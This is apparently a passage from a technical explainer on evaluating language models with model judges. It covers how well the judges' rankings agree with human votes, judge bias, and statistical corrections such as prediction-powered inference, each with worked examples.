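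A newer comparison, *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), used six judge set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score long research reports. The judges' rankings of the systems had a tau of 0.40 to 0.53 with the experts' preferences. Where the experts agreed with each other, tau was 0.60 to 0.73. The paper concludes that its findings don't depend on the choice of judge. But judges can give consistent results without being right, and a tau of 0.40 means they put about 30% of pairs in the opposite order from the experts.

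The results were worse in marketing. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that the judges' rankings typically had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 or less with those of human panels, and that changing the judge often reordered the models. It advises against using the judges to select models.

Changing the language doesn't always cause such problems. On Han and Kim's non-English battles, tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, much as it did on the English ones. But these battles pooled many languages and came from Arena's general users, so the result doesn't show how a judge would do on Basque legal questions. An operator has to collect at least some votes on the niche task itself.

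### Planting a mistake on purpose

*RankJudge* tests whether judges can find deliberate flaws, so it doesn't rely on anyone's preferences. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about documents on machine learning, biomedicine and finance, with a single flaw in one conversation of each pair. For example, the assistant might contradict an earlier claim or invent an answer that isn't in the document. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the turn with the flaw and names the type of flaw. This is stricter than counting votes, where a judge can choose the right answer for the wrong reason.

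The pairs can contain errors. Automatic checks removed nearly a third of the 1,200 pairs. The researchers then inspected 120 of the remaining pairs that distinguished between the judges, and found that 17 were ambiguous or mislabelled. These were concentrated among the pairs hardest for the judges, so they also dropped the hardest 5%.

Having a competitor write the test had a larger effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 1,959 points and GPT-5.5 was second with 1,867. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh place and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98). Any model that writes the test should therefore not be one of the judges being compared.

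Opus 4.7 remained less accurate than the older Opus 4.6 after four revisions of the instructions, including hints and more explicit reasoning. The researchers conclude that switching judges works better than rewriting the prompt. This is consistent with *JuStRank*, where the large differences came from asking for a different kind of verdict.

The same idea also works in specialized fields. A pharmacist could change one dose or leave out one warning in each of several good answers, then check whether the judge detects the errors. This tests whether the judge can catch mistakes that matter, but not whether its choices between two correct answers match users' preferences.

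### When errors cancel, and when they don't

Defenders of model judges reply that a ranking doesn't need every verdict to be right, because individual errors partly cancel over many battles. As in the pharmacy example, mistakes that don't depend on which model wrote the answer shrink a lead without reversing it. If experts prefer A to B in 60% of battles and a judge matches them 65% of the time, the judge picks A in 53%. Detecting A's lead then takes about 2,900 battles with the judge, compared with about 263 expert votes. At $2.60 per 1,000 judgments, judging those battles with the answers in both orders costs about $15.

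The argument fails if the errors favour one model. If the judge also marks A down for its style, and this lowers A's win rate by 4 percentage points to 49%, the order reverses. An overall agreement rate doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the operator should check agreement separately for each model. If the judge agrees with voters 75% of the time when they prefer A's rival but only 55% of the time when they prefer A, it is probably biased against A.

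*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) examines when a judge that makes errors can still be used to rank models correctly. If the judge marks answers only as good or bad and treats every model alike, the true order can still be recovered. With three or more grades, this no longer holds. For example, if bad answers deserve 0 points, acceptable ones 1 and good ones 2, a model A with half good and half bad answers should average 1.0. Model B, with 90% acceptable and 10% bad answers, should average 0.9. A judge that mistakes half of all good answers for acceptable ones gives A an average of 0.75 and B 0.9, which puts B ahead. The judge treats both models alike, but its error lowers only A's score because B has no good answers.

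Different judges also tend to disagree with voters on the same battles. In the 2,351 battles that Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite had all decided, Han and Kim found that all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. The judges may share a bias, but some voters may also have picked the worse answer. Voter mistakes probably explain a good part of the difference, because the three judges shared only one wrong result among the 23 clear pairs.

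An operator with no human votes might accept a result only if a judge from another company confirms it. When Han and Kim required Haiku and Luna to agree, the two judges agreed on eight of 23 pairs and were right on seven of them, which left 15 pairs without a result. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs but were both wrong on one. A second judge can therefore expose a bad one, but not an error that both judges make.

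*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that a high correlation between rankings can hide disagreement on individual cases, and recommends reporting both the correlation and the case-by-case agreement. Case-by-case agreement matters most if the operator also wants to use individual verdicts, for example to choose training examples or find prompts on which a model fails.

### Errors and tastes in the human ranking

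A substitute can also disagree with the human ranking because the human ranking is wrong. September's two-point gap at the top of Text Arena, for example, had a margin of error of 6.4 points. If the true gap was two points, a human ranking with that much uncertainty would put the two models in the wrong order 27% of the time, and the test would then count a perfect substitute's correct order as a mistake.

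To find out how much agreement is possible, an operator can split the human votes at random into two halves and rank the models with each. If the tau between the two rankings is 0.85, a substitute with a tau of 0.83 is doing about as well as another set of human votes of the same size. If the tau between them is 0.98, the substitute has room to improve. Each ranking uses only half the votes, so the full human ranking is somewhat more reliable than this comparison suggests.

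The split doesn't reveal errors that both halves share, such as a preference for long answers. A judge trained on these votes will learn the same preference and score higher on the test for it. AutoEval's high correlation therefore shows only that it predicts what Arena's voters like. Arena says its reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 and GPT-5 do as judges. Some of that advantage may come from learning voters' habits that an expert would consider mistakes.

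Chen and colleagues found that voters' standards also change over time. Arena therefore combines old votes with recent ones when it trains the reward model. A judge that agreed well with voters last year needs to be tested again on new votes, particularly if the competing models have changed too.

### Correcting many judge votes with a few human ones

An operator who has human votes on some battles can use them to correct the judge as well as to test it. Prediction-powered inference, the general form of the correction in the pharmacy example, uses this formula:

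corrected win rate = judge on all battles − (judge on the human-labelled battles − humans on the same battles)

Suppose the judge picks A over B in 60% of 10,000 battles. On 300 randomly chosen battles with human votes, the judge picks A in 61% and the humans pick A in 55%. The judge overrates A by 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of how often humans pick A is 60 − 6 = 54%.

The uncertainty has two parts. The average over 10,000 battles has a standard error of only √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000), or 0.5 percentage points. The estimate of the judge's error is much less certain because it rests on 300 battles. For each of these, the operator records +1 if only the judge chose A, −1 if only the human did, and 0 if they agreed. If s² is the variance of these numbers, then

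standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000 + s² / 300)

If the judge and the humans disagree in 25% of battles, s² is 0.25 − 0.06² = 0.246. The standard error is then 2.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 60%. The humans' 55% alone has a margin of error of 5.6 points, slightly less than the corrected estimate's 5.7, so adding the 10,000 judge votes has not made the estimate more precise.

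A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight w:

corrected win rate = humans − w × (judge on the human-labelled battles − judge on all battles)

Setting w = 1 gives the original formula, and setting w = 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's votes follow the humans'. In the example it is about 0.49, which gives an estimate of 54.5%. The table shows what the judge adds to the 300 human votes at different rates of agreement, assuming the operator finds the best weight.

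| Judge agrees with humans in | Margin with w = 1 | Equivalent human votes | Margin with the best w | Equivalent human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of battles | ±6.7 points | 210 | ±5.4 points | 326 |
| 75% | ±5.7 | 293 | ±4.9 | 392 |
| 90% | ±3.6 | 717 | ±3.5 | 797 |

A judge as good as o3 was on *SciArena* would thus help only as much as about 26 extra votes. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) similarly notes that the unweighted correction is right on average but, with a poor judge, can require more human data than using no judge at all.

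Measured savings in human votes have been moderate. *AutoEval Done Right* found that GPT-4's judgments could make human votes up to 50% more informative, so that 300 votes were as useful as 450. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that this kind of correction can't save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates. This limit is harder to apply to matters of taste, which have no answer key for measuring accuracy, but it suggests that judges will help least with the newest and strongest models.

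Improving the judge's predictions before the correction may help. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) starts with a small Llama judge that agreed with Chatbot Arena's voters 62.9% of the time, and adjusts its predictions using information such as answer length and model names.

The human-labelled battles have to be a random sample of the whole set. If users vote mainly on easy prompts, the correction will remove the judge's error on easy prompts and leave its error on hard ones. The operator should also choose the sample before seeing the judge's results, since checking only surprising verdicts would exaggerate the error.

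*AutoEval Done Right* applies the correction to the Bradley-Terry fit, so ranking ten models this way doesn't take 300 votes on each of the 45 pairs. The paper then gives the same rank to models whose intervals overlap.

### Placing a model that has no human votes

A new model has no human votes with which to measure the judge's error, so the operator has to assume that the judge treats it much like earlier models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, turn this assumption into a method. They first estimate the old models' strengths from human votes, then learn how each judge's verdicts relate to them:

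P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c × (a − b) + h))

The sensitivity c measures how strongly the judge responds to a gap that humans see, and h is its bias towards features such as length. Once both are known, the operator can use the judge's verdicts on the new model to estimate how humans would vote. Suppose the judge picks the new model over an old one in 69% of battles, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.8. If 0.2 of this comes from longer answers and c is 2, the gap on the human scale is (0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.3, or 52 points. Humans should therefore prefer the new model in about 57% of battles.

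On Chatbot Arena data, this method estimated the scores and ranks of new models more accurately than competing methods. However, Zhou and colleagues prove that extra judge votes can't remove the uncertainty in the human scale, so a new model's score will remain uncertain if only a few people have compared the old models. The method also misses any bias that the measured features don't capture, such as a judge's liking for the new model's sense of humour.

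Ignoring the judge's errors makes a new score look too certain. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) treated 30 models as new and calculated 90% intervals for their Bradley-Terry scores. When the researchers counted judge votes as if people had cast them, the intervals contained the human score for only 22 of the 30 models (about 73%). Their corrected intervals contained it for 28. The corrected intervals had a median width of 0.15 on the strength scale, or about 26 points, which is narrow enough to place a new model roughly but too wide to separate close leaders.
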